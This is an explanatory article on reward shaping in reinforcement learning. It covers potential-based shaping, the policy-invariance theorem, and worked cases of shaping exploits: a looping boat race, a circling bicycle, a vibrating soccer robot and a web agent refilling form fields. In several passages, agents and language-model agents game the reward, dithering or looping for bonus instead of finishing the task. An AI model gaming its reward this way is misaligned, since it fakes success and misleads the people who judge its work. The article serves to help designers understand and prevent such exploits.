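# Exploits created by non-potential shaping rewards

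## What shaping rewards are and when they leave the task unchanged

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Reward shaping adds further rewards or penalties to the ones that state the task, usually because the task's own rewards come too rarely to learn from. Because the agent trains on the sum of all these rewards, some behaviour other than the task may earn more than the task does. Whether this can happen depends on the form of the added rewards, and a proof of a few lines shows that it cannot happen with one form, potential-based shaping.

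### A task that pays only at the goal

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents on a small navigation task. A 9×9 grid has a start in one corner and a goal in the opposite corner, with a line of lava between them that has a single opening. The state is whatever determines what can happen next, which here is the grid's layout and the agent's position and heading. At each step the agent chooses an action, such as turning or moving forward, and a new state follows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal, steps into lava or uses up its 324 steps. Goal and lava are terminal states, which means no further reward can come after the agent reaches them.

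The agent's aim is a high return, the discounted sum of the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … of an episode:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In this task it is 0.99. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps ÷ 324) for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Its return is about 0.78 if it arrives on its 20th step and about 0.06 if it arrives on its 200th. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, which here means crossing quickly and safely.

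That reward defines the task clearly but gives an untrained agent little to learn from. The agent moves more or less at random, and every episode returns zero until it happens upon the goal, so an episode in which it got as far as the opening scores no better than one it spent turning on the spot. Parr (2024) points out in *Shaping*, a university lecture, that random behaviour may never reach the rewarded state. When the agent does reach it, a single reward follows a long run of actions, some useful and some not, so it is hard to tell which ones helped. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of a football player who receives credit only when someone scores.

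Both problems occur even on a 9×9 grid. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained ten agents on the goal reward alone for three million steps each. The agents reached the goal in an average of 76% of final test episodes, and one never learned the task. In the five runs whose failures the researchers examined, agents often died in lava early on but later mostly ran out of time. In 88% of those timeouts, the agent had not found the opening in the lava line and so had never crossed it.

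### Adding a shaping term

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In Parr's example, a trainer teaching a dog to fetch slippers from a closet first rewards it for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The trainer can change the rewards as the dog improves. Parr doubts this is practical with robots and algorithms, whose designers commonly specify the extra rewards in advance.

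The base reward R defines the task. The shaping term F is any reward or penalty that the designer adds to guide or speed up learning. On the grid, F might be a bonus for each step that brings the agent nearer to the goal, or a penalty for standing next to lava. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, that the agent trains on the total reward, R + F, but the designer still judges it by R alone.

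In work on language models, a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers often supplies the whole reward, and "shaping" can mean rescaling its scores. For example, the method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts a reference answer's score from each score and passes the difference through a sigmoid, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. This transforms one learned reward rather than adding a term to a base reward, so results about added terms do not apply to it. Bahrpeyma accordingly classifies learned reward models as reward replacement. Some language-model training does add reward terms, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each additional component gives the policy something new to exploit.

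Because a return is a sum, the total return of any behaviour splits into a base part and a shaping part. Write G_R and G_F for the expected discounted totals of the two, let T be the behaviour that does the task best, and let X be some other behaviour from the same starting state. The agent does better with X exactly when

G_F(X) − G_F(T) > G_R(T) − G_R(X).

The left side is the extra shaping reward that X collects, and the right side is the base reward that it gives up. When X gives up some base reward and the inequality still holds, X is a shaping exploit, because it earns more than doing the task only as a result of the added term.

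A shaping term is safe when its discounted total from a given state is the same for every behaviour. No behaviour can then use shaping reward to make up for lost base reward.

### Potential-based shaping

It may seem that a term with the same total for every behaviour could not guide an agent at all. It can, because the total may be fixed while the individual payments vary from step to step. To build such a term, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is, and pays for each move from s to s′ the amount

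F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action. The potential of every terminal state is zero. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, and so does each later pair. Only the two ends survive:

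γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a terminal state, then Φ(s_T) = 0 and the total is −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. This total doesn't depend on what the agent did along the way. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero (for γ below 1 and bounded potentials) and the total is again −Φ(s₀).

For example, a corridor has two cells, A and B, and a goal beyond B. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = −2, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(goal) = 0.

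| Behaviour from A | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, goal | 1.1, 1 | 1.1 + 0.9 = 2 |
| A, B, A, B, goal | 1.1, −0.8, 1.1, 1 | 1.1 − 0.72 + 0.891 + 0.729 = 2 |
| Stay at A for ever | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, … | 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2 |

The agent receives 0.2 for every step it spends standing still. The detour from A to B and back yields 1.1 − 0.72 = 0.38, but it also delays everything that follows by two steps. That delay reduces the value of what follows from 2 to 1.62, a loss of exactly 0.38. Bahrpeyma warns against the common misstatement that loops earn no shaping reward under this scheme. Individual steps of a loop may well earn shaping reward, but because of the cancellation, looping can't raise the whole shaped return.

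When an episode ends because it reaches the time limit, the potential of its last state may not be zero, so γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the total. On the lava grid γ³²⁴ is about 0.04, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar conclude that this remainder is at most about 4% of the largest potential. They also note that the cancellation holds for each path individually, which matters because their agents act on a view of the small square of grid around them instead of the full state.

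The converse also holds. Suppose that every path from each state s collects the same discounted shaping total, c(s). A path that first steps to s′ collects F(s, a, s′) + γc(s′), which must equal c(s). Setting Φ = −c gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A shaping term that meets the criterion on every path is therefore potential-based, even if its designer didn't think of it that way.

### What the 1999 theorem covers

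*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves the standard result, which has two directions. The sufficiency direction is that if F is potential-based, the total reward and the base reward have the same optimal policies, for any environment and any base reward. The proof shows that shaping changes the value of an action, meaning the expected return after taking action a in state s and continuing as well as possible, from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted amount is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. Klassen's seminar slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), add that the same shift holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum on the total reward falls short by the same amount on the base reward. When γ = 1, the theorem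 also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state where rewards stop. Lu and colleagues proved a counterpart for games with several players, in which potential-based shaping does not change the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

The necessity half is easier to misread. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the theorem in full: if F is not potential-based, there exist a transition function (the rule for which state follows which action) and a base reward for which no policy that is optimal for the total reward is optimal for the base reward. The designer fixes F first, and for any non-potential F, someone can then find an environment and a task in which that F does damage.

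The proof idea is that if F is not potential-based, one can construct two routes from the same state whose shaping totals differ by some amount Δ. Suppose the agent's only decision is which route to take, and the base reward is Δ/2 higher for the route with the smaller shaping total. That route is then better by Δ/2 under the base reward but worse by Δ/2 under the total reward.

A non-potential term does not necessarily do harm in the task for which it was written. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". For example, suppose a shaping term on the lava grid gives the goal reward a second time. Its total depends on whether and when the agent reaches the goal, so it is not potential-based, but it doubles every return and therefore leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. If the task's real goal moves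 to another cell while the old bonus stays in place, the same term can draw the agent away from the task. By the inequality above, a term also does no harm to the optimum if the differences in shaping total are always smaller than the base reward at stake.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of changes that are harmless in a given environment. A new reward function R₂ keeps the optimal policies of the old one if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

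expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Ψ plays the part of the best achievable return under the new reward, and it can be almost anything so long as the same actions attain it. This set is wider than potential-based shaping. It is also much less use to a designer, because checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, and that is what the training was supposed to find out. The attraction of the potential-based form is that a designer can verify it from the formula for F alone, before knowing anything about how the environment behaves.

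The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, and an agent may still fail to learn one of them. Parr notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the optimal policies don't change. On the lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried two potentials of the exact form given above. With one based on the length of the shortest path around the lava, average final success rose from 76% to 93%. With one based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, it was 61%, and their main measure of learning speed showed no clear difference from no shaping. Each condition had only ten runs, all with one learning algorithm, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Their non-potential control did much worse. It used the same straight-line distance but rewarded progress without penalizing moves back, and none of the 20 agents trained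 on it, across the lava task and a similar one with a wall, learned to reach the goal.

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to non-potential terms, which can cause different kinds of failure. If the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, it may gain more by returning to the same state than it loses through delay. Rewarding progress without a matching penalty for retreat creates a less obvious loop of this kind, as with the simulated bicycle that rode in circles instead of to its destination. A constant reward per step can make it worthwhile to put off finishing, and a constant penalty can make it worthwhile to end the episode early, even by failing. Penalties on risky or resource-intensive actions can produce an inaction optimum, where doing nothing earns the highest return, or a learning trap, where a better policy exists but every small change from doing nothing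 earns less.

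## Repeatable bonuses that pay more than finishing the task

The simplest shaping exploit needs only a bonus that the agent can trigger more than once. A designer might reward the agent for touching a ball, passing a checkpoint or entering a promising room, assuming it will do so on the way to the goal. If the agent can return to its earlier state and trigger the bonus again, it can repeat this loop for a net gain in shaping reward each time. Finishing the task usually ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more bonuses. Whether the agent gets more reward by finishing or by looping indefinitely then depends on the size of the bonus, the length of the loop, the distance to the goal and the discount factor.

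### When a loop beats the goal

Suppose a loop begins where the agent stands, takes k steps and pays b on the last of them. The first payment arrives on step k and is worth bγ^(k−1). Each later payment arrives k steps after the one before, so it is worth γ^k times as much. An agent that loops for ever collects

bγ^(k−1) + bγ^(2k−1) + bγ^(3k−1) + … = bγ^(k−1) ÷ (1 − γ^k).

Reaching the goal pays a base reward of R. If the agent goes straight there and arrives on step T, that is worth γ^(T−1)R. The loop wins when

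bγ^(k−1) ÷ (1 − γ^k) > γ^(T−1)R.

Let γ = 0.99, and put a goal worth 10 at a distance of 50 steps. A four-step loop that pays 0.5 is then worth about 12.3 and the goal about 6.1. The bonus is a twentieth of the goal reward, which looks modest on paper, and it still makes the goal worth avoiding. Rearranging the inequality gives the largest bonus that does no harm:

b = Rγ^(T−k)(1 − γ^k),

which is about 0.25 here.

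Without a time limit, looping for a while and then finishing is never the best choice. One lap gives a bonus of 0.5 at the end of four steps, worth 0.485 at the start of the lap. It also delays the goal by four steps, which reduces the 6.1 from finishing by about 4%, or 0.24. The lap is therefore worth taking, and because it returns the agent to where it started, it is worth taking every time, so the optimal agent never finishes. With a bonus below 0.25, a lap loses more than it gains, and the optimal agent never loops.

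The table keeps the goal at 10 and the distance at 50 steps, and changes the discount factor and the loop.

| γ | Steps in loop | Value of looping with b = 0.5 | Value of goal | Loop wins if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 2.31 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 12.3 | 6.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 4 | 125 | 9.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 24.9 | 6.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 8 | 6.03 | 6.11 | 0.51 |
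| 0.99 | 20 | 2.27 | 6.11 | 1.35 |

A loop can be worth more than the goal at both low and high discount factors. An agent with a low γ barely values a goal 50 steps away, so it prefers a small bonus it can collect soon. An agent with a γ very near 1 values the goal almost in full, but it also values thousands of future laps. The largest bonus that doesn't make this loop worth more than the goal is about 0.31, and that limit applies when γ is near 0.98. A bonus of 0.5 therefore beats the goal whatever γ the designer chooses. With γ = 1 and no time limit, the loop's total grows without bound, so no finite goal reward is large enough.

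When γ is close to 1, a loop that gives a bonus b every k steps is worth roughly (b ÷ k) ÷ (1 − γ), so halving the loop's length about doubles its value. The most dangerous bonuses are those an agent can trigger again by taking one step back and one step forward.

The safe limit on a bonus falls as the goal gets farther away. If the goal is 200 steps away instead of 50, the limit for the four-step loop drops from 0.25 to about 0.055. Designers add shaping mainly when the goal is far off, so the limit is lowest on the tasks that most need a noticeable bonus. The loop can also draw the agent away when it is close to the goal. One step from the goal, finishing is worth 10, while the original loop is worth 12.3 once the agent is there. The agent therefore gets a higher return by going back to any such loop within 20 steps than by finishing.

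These figures assume that the agent reaches the goal whenever it tries, but an agent in training often fails. Suppose the bonus is 0.2, which by the calculation above leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the agent's attempts at the goal succeed only half the time and otherwise earn nothing. An attempt is then worth about 3.1 and the loop about 4.9. The agent does better to loop, and it can get stuck there because looping gives it no practice at reaching the goal.

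Designers usually respond to a bonus that causes bad behaviour by making it smaller. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe designers multiplying the added reward by a coefficient and lowering it until the bad behaviour disappears. They object that this may also remove the bonus's benefit and does not in general guarantee that the original optimal policies are preserved. The inequality shows how small the coefficient must be for a single known loop, but designers can't apply it to a loop that nobody has noticed.

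### Looping first and finishing late

Most training episodes have a time limit, which changes the best behaviour. Near the end, the agent has time for only a few more laps, so reaching the goal earns more reward than continuing to loop. An example is the original setup, with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5, a four-step loop and a goal 50 steps away, but with every episode ending after 200 steps.

| Behaviour | Total return | Base return | Outcome |
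|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 6.1 | 6.1 | Finishes on step 50 |
| Loop until time runs out | 10.7 | 0 | Never finishes |
| Loop 37 times, then go to the goal | 10.9 | 1.4 | Finishes on step 198 |

The third behaviour is the best of them, and it reaches the goal in every episode. A designer who tracks only the success rate sees 100% and concludes that the bonus is working, even though the agent has given up more than three quarters of its base return.

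In this example, the optimal agent goes straight to the goal when the bonus is below about 0.25. Between 0.25 and about 0.61, it loops until the last moment and then goes to the goal. It abandons the goal only above 0.61. Raising the bonus from 0.2 to 0.6 would therefore reduce an optimal agent's discounted base return from 6.1 to 1.4 without changing its success rate. Discounted base return and average episode length both reveal the problem. Undiscounted base return may not, because if the goal gives a reward of 10 whenever the agent arrives, arriving at step 198 scores the same as arriving at step 50.

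This timing requires the agent to know how many steps remain. If its observations don't include that information, it can't wait for the right moment to finish, so it has to learn either to finish or to keep looping. The agent may then never finish, even though a perfectly timed finish would have earned slightly more.

### Touching the ball and watching the screen

The standard example of a repeatable bonus comes from robot soccer. Ng and colleagues describe a robot that received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. In Forbes and colleagues' retelling, the robot kept touching the ball this way instead of playing.

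A good player touches the ball often, so the bonus tracked something useful. But a touch is easy to repeat. If the robot can break contact on one step and make it again on the next, the loop has two steps, the shortest that a bonus for a fresh touch allows. In the table above, a two-step loop needs a bonus of only 0.12 to be worth more than a goal worth 10. Scoring also takes a long sequence of actions against opponents, so an unskilled player is unlikely to succeed, which further reduces the value of trying. The case is anecdotal, but it shows the mechanism in a simple form, because the vibrating robot earns the bonus with every touch without getting any closer to a goal.

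Some bonuses are repeatable even though their designers meant them to run out. Exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching situations that it can't yet predict, and the reward should fade as the agent learns. Forbes and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which researchers placed a screen showing random images in a simulated maze. The images stayed unpredictable however long the agent watched, so the bonus never faded, and the agent stayed in front of the screen. They also mention a programmer who met a similar problem while training an agent to play Pokémon, caused by the game's flickering scenery. Because an agent can collect these bonuses while standing still, a designer who checks only for back-and-forth movement would miss the exploit.

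### The boat race

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a repeatable bonus into an environment small enough to analyse completely. Their boat race is a simplified version of a failure in the video game CoastRunners. It takes place on a 5×5 grid with walls around the edge and one in the middle, which leaves a ring of eight cells. Four of those cells carry arrows that point clockwise. The map in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, has this arrangement inside the outer walls:

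| Start | → | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| ↑ | Wall | ↓ |
| Corner | ← | Corner |

The agent steers a boat up, down, left or right for 100 steps. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow adds 3. Leike and colleagues wanted the boat to complete laps as fast as possible. They measured this with a performance score that the agent never receives, calculated as the boat's total clockwise movement minus its total counter-clockwise movement.

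A boat that races clockwise from the start enters an arrow cell on every other step. Its rewards run +2, −1, +2, −1, and after 100 steps it has earned 50 and completed twelve and a half laps. A boat that moves back and forth between the start and the first arrow cell, just to the right, gets the same rewards and also earns 50, but makes no net clockwise progress.

Dithering in the boat race's two-cell loop earns exactly the same reward at each step as racing, so no discount factor can make one behaviour worth more than the other. This is a borderline case under the strict definition of a shaping exploit, which requires dithering to earn more than racing. Agents probably end up dithering because it is easier to learn. It requires the right action in two cells, while a full lap requires it in eight, and an agent that has learned only part of the lap earns less than one that has mastered the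 loop.

Leike and colleagues diagnose the problem as a reward that "is not potential shaped". With γ = 1, a potential-based term adds up to zero over any path that returns to its starting state, but stepping off an arrow cell and back on earns a bonus of 3. Using a potential-based term wouldn't completely fix the reward, though. A full lap also returns the boat to its starting cell, so a potential that depends only on the boat's position would give no net reward for laps either. The incentive to race has to come from a base reward that counts progress around the track, and the visible reward has no such part. The arrow bonuses serve as the base reward as well as guiding the agent.

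In 2017 Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the visible reward. They ran each algorithm 20 times, for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to collect a high visible reward by dithering, and both scored poorly on the hidden measure. Leike and colleagues did not consider this a fault in the algorithms, because the visible reward was the only one they received. Both algorithms needed a lot of tuning to maximize even the visible reward.

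Later researchers have found the same behaviour with newer methods. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from ten well-behaved boat-race agents, which were trained on the hidden score because an agent trained on the visible reward finds the exploit by itself.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the boat race into text and trained language models of four sizes on it, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, models of every size stepped back and forth on a single arrow cell. In 50-step episodes, the two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0, while constant clockwise movement would earn a hidden score of about 50. The 14-billion-parameter run did not fully converge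 because of the limited budget.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, because the models find the loop at once and never try a lap. That describes the training, but their figures suggest that more exploration would not have been enough. They also tested a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without training it on the task. It completed laps and scored 48 on the hidden measure, but its visible reward was 24, barely more than the dithering models received. A model that discovered the lap during training would therefore have gained almost no extra reward by switching to it. Consistent with this, a modest extra incentive for varied output did not stop the dithering, and a stronger one made the models produce incoherent text.

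The evidence that models dither without any training is weaker. GPT-5-mini settled into a two-cell loop late in an episode, but its prompt did not describe the objective or the rewards. Its average hidden score of about 13 amounts to a lap and a half of net progress, and its visible reward of about 9 was far below what steady dithering would have earned. That pattern looks more like confusion about the game than like successfully pursuing a bonus.

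### Paying a web agent for each field it fills

Developers now train language models to operate websites, and the same mistake is easy to make on these long tasks. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, gives the example of completing a web form. The agent has to open the page, fill in the fields, reach the review step and submit. An untrained agent rarely submits the form, so a developer is tempted to reward each step. Verma warns that if filling a field earns its own reward, the agent learns to fill fields repeatedly and never submits the form.

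For example, suppose the form has five fields, filling a field earns a reward of 0.1 each time, submitting the form earns 1, and the episode allows 50 actions without discounting. Verma's main remedy is to gate the step rewards by multiplying them by 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails.

| Behaviour | Return without a gate | Return with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Fill five fields and submit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
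| Fill fields for all 50 actions | 5.0 | 0 |
| Fill fields for 49 actions, then submit | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Without the gate, submitting earns 1 but forfeits 0.1 for every remaining action, so it increases the total reward only within about the last ten actions. An agent that can't tell when it has reached them does better by never submitting. With the gate, endless filling earns nothing, and the failure that Verma describes disappears.

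The bottom row of the table doesn't change, however, because a gate that checks only whether the form went through still rewards every needless action before submission, as with the agent that loops first and finishes late. Verma's full scheme includes two further measures. The first penalizes repeating the same action. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 for each repeat would cancel the gain, although an agent could avoid a check for identical actions by alternating between fields or typing different values. The second rewards a verified state instead of an action. A program checks that a field holds the correct value, so clicks and keystrokes alone earn nothing. If the program assesses the form once, at the end, five correct fields can earn at most 0.5. If it rewards each field as soon as it becomes correct, the agent can clear the field and fill it again for another reward, unless the environment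 gives each bonus only once.

Verma also explains why a strict gate can fail at the start of training. When every attempt fails, the gate cancels every step reward, and the agent is back to a task that pays nothing until it happens to succeed. He therefore sorts rewards by when they should apply:

- Rewards for valid output and safe conduct, and penalties for loops, apply at all times.
- Rewards for progress apply when a check of the page confirms that something has changed.
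- Rewards for efficiency and for a good route apply only after confirmed progress or success.

For early training he suggests a graded gate, which gives the agent something to learn from by letting failed attempts keep part of the gated reward, and then a strict gate once the agent sometimes succeeds. In the example, a graded gate can bring back the original exploit. If failed attempts keep a fraction g of their field bonuses, endless filling earns 5g, which exceeds the 1.5 for prompt completion when g is above 0.3. A developer who uses a graded gate therefore has to keep g low or switch to a strict gate before the agent gets good at filling fields.

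Verma reports no training run for the form-filling case, so it is an experienced developer's warning. The nearest measured case in the book is a search agent that earned extra rewards for things like supporting its answers with retrieved text and keeping search costs down. When Verma added these to the reward for a correct answer, the training reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. He then multiplied the extra rewards by a factor that is zero when an answer has no overlap with the correct one and rises as the overlap grows, and he reports that this version worked. The result supports using this kind of gating to stop extra rewards from competing with the task. It is weaker evidence about repeated collection, because the search agent's main problem was that its extra rewards were easier to improve than its answers.

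## Progress rewards that pay for approach but not for retreat

A bonus for a single event, such as touching a ball, gives an agent no guidance until the event occurs. Designers who want steadier guidance often reward each step nearer to the goal instead. Many of them leave out the matching penalty for steps away from it, so the agent can back away without losing reward and then earn the same progress reward again. The omission can look sensible because the way around an obstacle may lead away from the goal for a while, and a designer may not want to penalize an agent for taking it.

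### What a loop earns

Let the potential Φ(s) be the negative of the distance to the goal, so that it rises as the agent approaches. A one-sided progress bonus is then

F(s, s′) = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)).

The bonus equals the size of any rise in the potential Φ and is zero when Φ falls. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that under this rule, every loop on which Φ varies earns a positive total bonus. A loop ends where it began, so the rises and falls in Φ around it have the same total size. If V is the total variation, meaning the sum of the sizes of all the changes, then the rises add up to V/2, which is the total bonus for the loop.

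For example, an agent visits points 5, 3, 4 and 2 metres from the goal and then returns to the first.

| Step | One-sided bonus | With a charge for retreat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m to 3 m | 2 | 2 |
| 3 m to 4 m | 0 | −1 |
| 4 m to 2 m | 2 | 2 |
| 2 m to 5 m | 0 | −3 |
| Whole loop | 4 | 0 |

The total variation V is 2 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8, and the agent earns half of it on each loop. If the agent repeats a loop of L steps forever, the discounted total is at most (V/2) ÷ (1 − γ^L), so we can compare looping with finishing as we would for any repeatable bonus.

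Loops are harder to find with a one-sided progress bonus than with a bonus for one event. A designer who rewards ball touches can at least ask how a robot might touch the ball twice. With a progress bonus, any two neighbouring states form a loop that earns repeated reward if their potentials differ and the agent can move both ways between them. On a grid, this includes most pairs of neighbouring cells.

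The bonus also distorts the behaviour of agents that do finish. An agent whose path raises the potential by N overall, with total variation V, earns (V + N)/2. It earns 10 for a direct approach over 10 metres, but 13 if it retreats by a metre three times along the way, because V rises from 10 to 16.

When the potential is the negative of distance, V can't exceed the length of the path, so a loop earns at most half as much reward per metre as heading straight for the goal. With discounting, an agent therefore exploits the bonus best by approaching the goal first and looping once it is close, rather than looping at its starting point.

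### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to keep the bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. The agent used one network for balance and another for steering.

In the usual account, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Forbes and colleagues describe small circles near a goal that the bicycle never reached, while others place the circles near the start.

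If the goal lies outside a circle of radius r, the nearest and farthest points of the circle differ in distance to the goal by 2r. Each lap therefore earns 2r for 2πr metres of riding, or about 0.32 per metre, regardless of the circle's size or position. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 per metre, but only for 1,000 metres. Without discounting, a circling bicycle exceeds that total after about 3,100 metres and keeps earning reward. A circle centred exactly on the goal would earn nothing because the distance never changes, so a bicycle that "circled the goal" for reward must have ridden off centre.

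An agent that had fully optimized a discounted one-sided bonus would have ridden most of the way to the goal and circled near it. Circling near the start is a poorer exploit, but it may be easier to learn. For an agent that still falls over often, a steady turn could be safer than a long ride in a particular direction.

Parr's lecture slides for Brown University (2024) give a different cause for the circling. In that version, the extra reward is for balancing, and it accumulates until it outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. The agent then rides in circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. This fault would need a different repair. A penalty for riding away from the goal reduces the value of a lap to zero if the circling comes from a one-sided progress bonus, but it would do little about a reward for staying upright, which the agent receives whichever direction it rides.

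The task did not require shaping. About twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent without shaping to keep a bicycle upright and steer it to a target.

### One distance measure, two kinds of shaping

The bicycle example doesn't include a comparison that isolates the effect of not penalizing retreat. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava-grid study does, because its non-potential control gave a bonus for approach but no penalty for retreat.

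The lava grid and its counterpart with a harmless wall both come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Each episode had a new map, so the position of the opening varied. In this comparison the agent had no memory and chose each action based only on its current view, a 7×7 square of cells. All agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and the researchers changed only the reward. They registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests before starting the runs. They judged the trained agents on the task alone, using 100 maps not used in training.

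The one-sided bonus and its potential-based counterpart both used the potential Φ = −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start, about 8.5 cells. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and one step directly towards the goal raises it by 1/8.5, or about 0.118.

To go back and forth between two neighbouring cells, the agent moves forward, turns twice, moves forward again and turns twice more. These six actions earn 0.118 under the one-sided bonus. Repeated for ever with γ = 0.99, the loop is worth

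0.118 ÷ (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0.

Crossing to the goal in 20 steps earns a base return of about 0.78 plus less than 1 in discounted progress bonuses. In cells in line with the goal, the loop is worth 2.0, which is more than that total. At the start, where the goal lies diagonally across the grid, a step gains only about 0.08 and the loop is worth about 1.4, so the agent earns more by moving closer before it starts looping.

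The table gives the results for ten runs per task.

| | No shaping | Potential-based | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success, wall task | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Final success, lava task | 76% | 61% | 0% |
| Runs that never learned, out of 20 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Early training episodes ending in lava | 22.5% | 53.3% | 7.7% |

The comparison is clearest in the wall task. Agents learned it without help and were almost as successful with potential-based shaping, but the one-sided bonus prevented all ten from learning it.

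The trained agents behaved as the calculation suggests. When they always took the action they rated highest, they returned to an earlier state in every episode on one task and in 99.7% of episodes on the other. The map doesn't change during an episode and these agents have no memory, so they take the same action each time they reach the same state. An agent that returns to a state once will therefore loop until time runs out.

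The agents also found better loops than the one in the calculation. In 324 steps an agent can complete the two-cell loop 54 times, which earns about 6.4 without discounting. In episodes that ran out of time, the agents collected between 11.0 and 11.5. Turning uses steps without earning anything, so a longer run between turns earns more per step. Moving three cells forward and three back takes ten actions and earns 0.354, or about 11.5 over a full episode. A designer who checked only the shortest loop would have underestimated the value of looping by almost half.

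With the potential-based version of the same signal, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.05 to 2.50. These totals are above zero because standing still earns a little on each step, as in the corridor example. The discounted total stays close to 1 whether the agent loops or finishes, so looping gave no meaningful advantage, although some agents still failed.

During the first 500,000 training steps on the lava task (last row of the table), agents with the one-sided bonus died least often, probably because an agent that shuttles between safe cells rarely goes near the lava. Judging the agents by deaths alone would therefore have favored the ones that never did the task.

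Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested only one bonus weight and one set of PPO settings. A much smaller bonus might have left the task worth doing, so the 20 failures don't rule out one-sided progress rewards at every weight. But the results show that replacing the one-sided formula with the potential-based one, at the same weight, can turn complete failure into near-complete success.

### Turning towards the goal and walking out again

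A progress reward can be one-sided even though its formula includes a charge for retreat. Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, came across such a case while training agents to find a place inside a building from a photograph taken there. The agent can move forward by 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 30°, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within a metre of the goal. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The reward, which came from earlier work by another group, had these parts:

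- 5 for stopping within one metre of the goal, and another 5 for stopping while facing it to within 25°
- the reduction in distance to the goal since the previous step, which is negative if the agent moves away
- the reduction in the angle between the agent's heading and the goal, in radians, which is negative if the agent turns away, but which counts only within one metre of the goal
- a penalty of 0.01 per step.

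The distance term penalizes retreat everywhere, but the angle term penalizes turning away only inside the one-metre circle, so the agent can avoid that penalty by turning away outside it. Yadav and colleagues found that their agent did this, repeatedly entering the circle, turning to look at the goal, moving out and turning back, without ever ending the episode.

The angle can fall by at most half a turn (π radians, or about 3.14) on each visit. Turning that far takes six actions inside the circle, and turning back takes six more outside. With one move in and one move out, the loop takes 14 actions and incurs 0.14 in step penalties. The changes in distance cancel, so the net gain is about 3.0 per loop. Four loops earn more than the 10 for stopping perfectly, and a full episode has room for 71. If the agent turns only 90° on each visit, it still nets about 1.5 for every eight actions.

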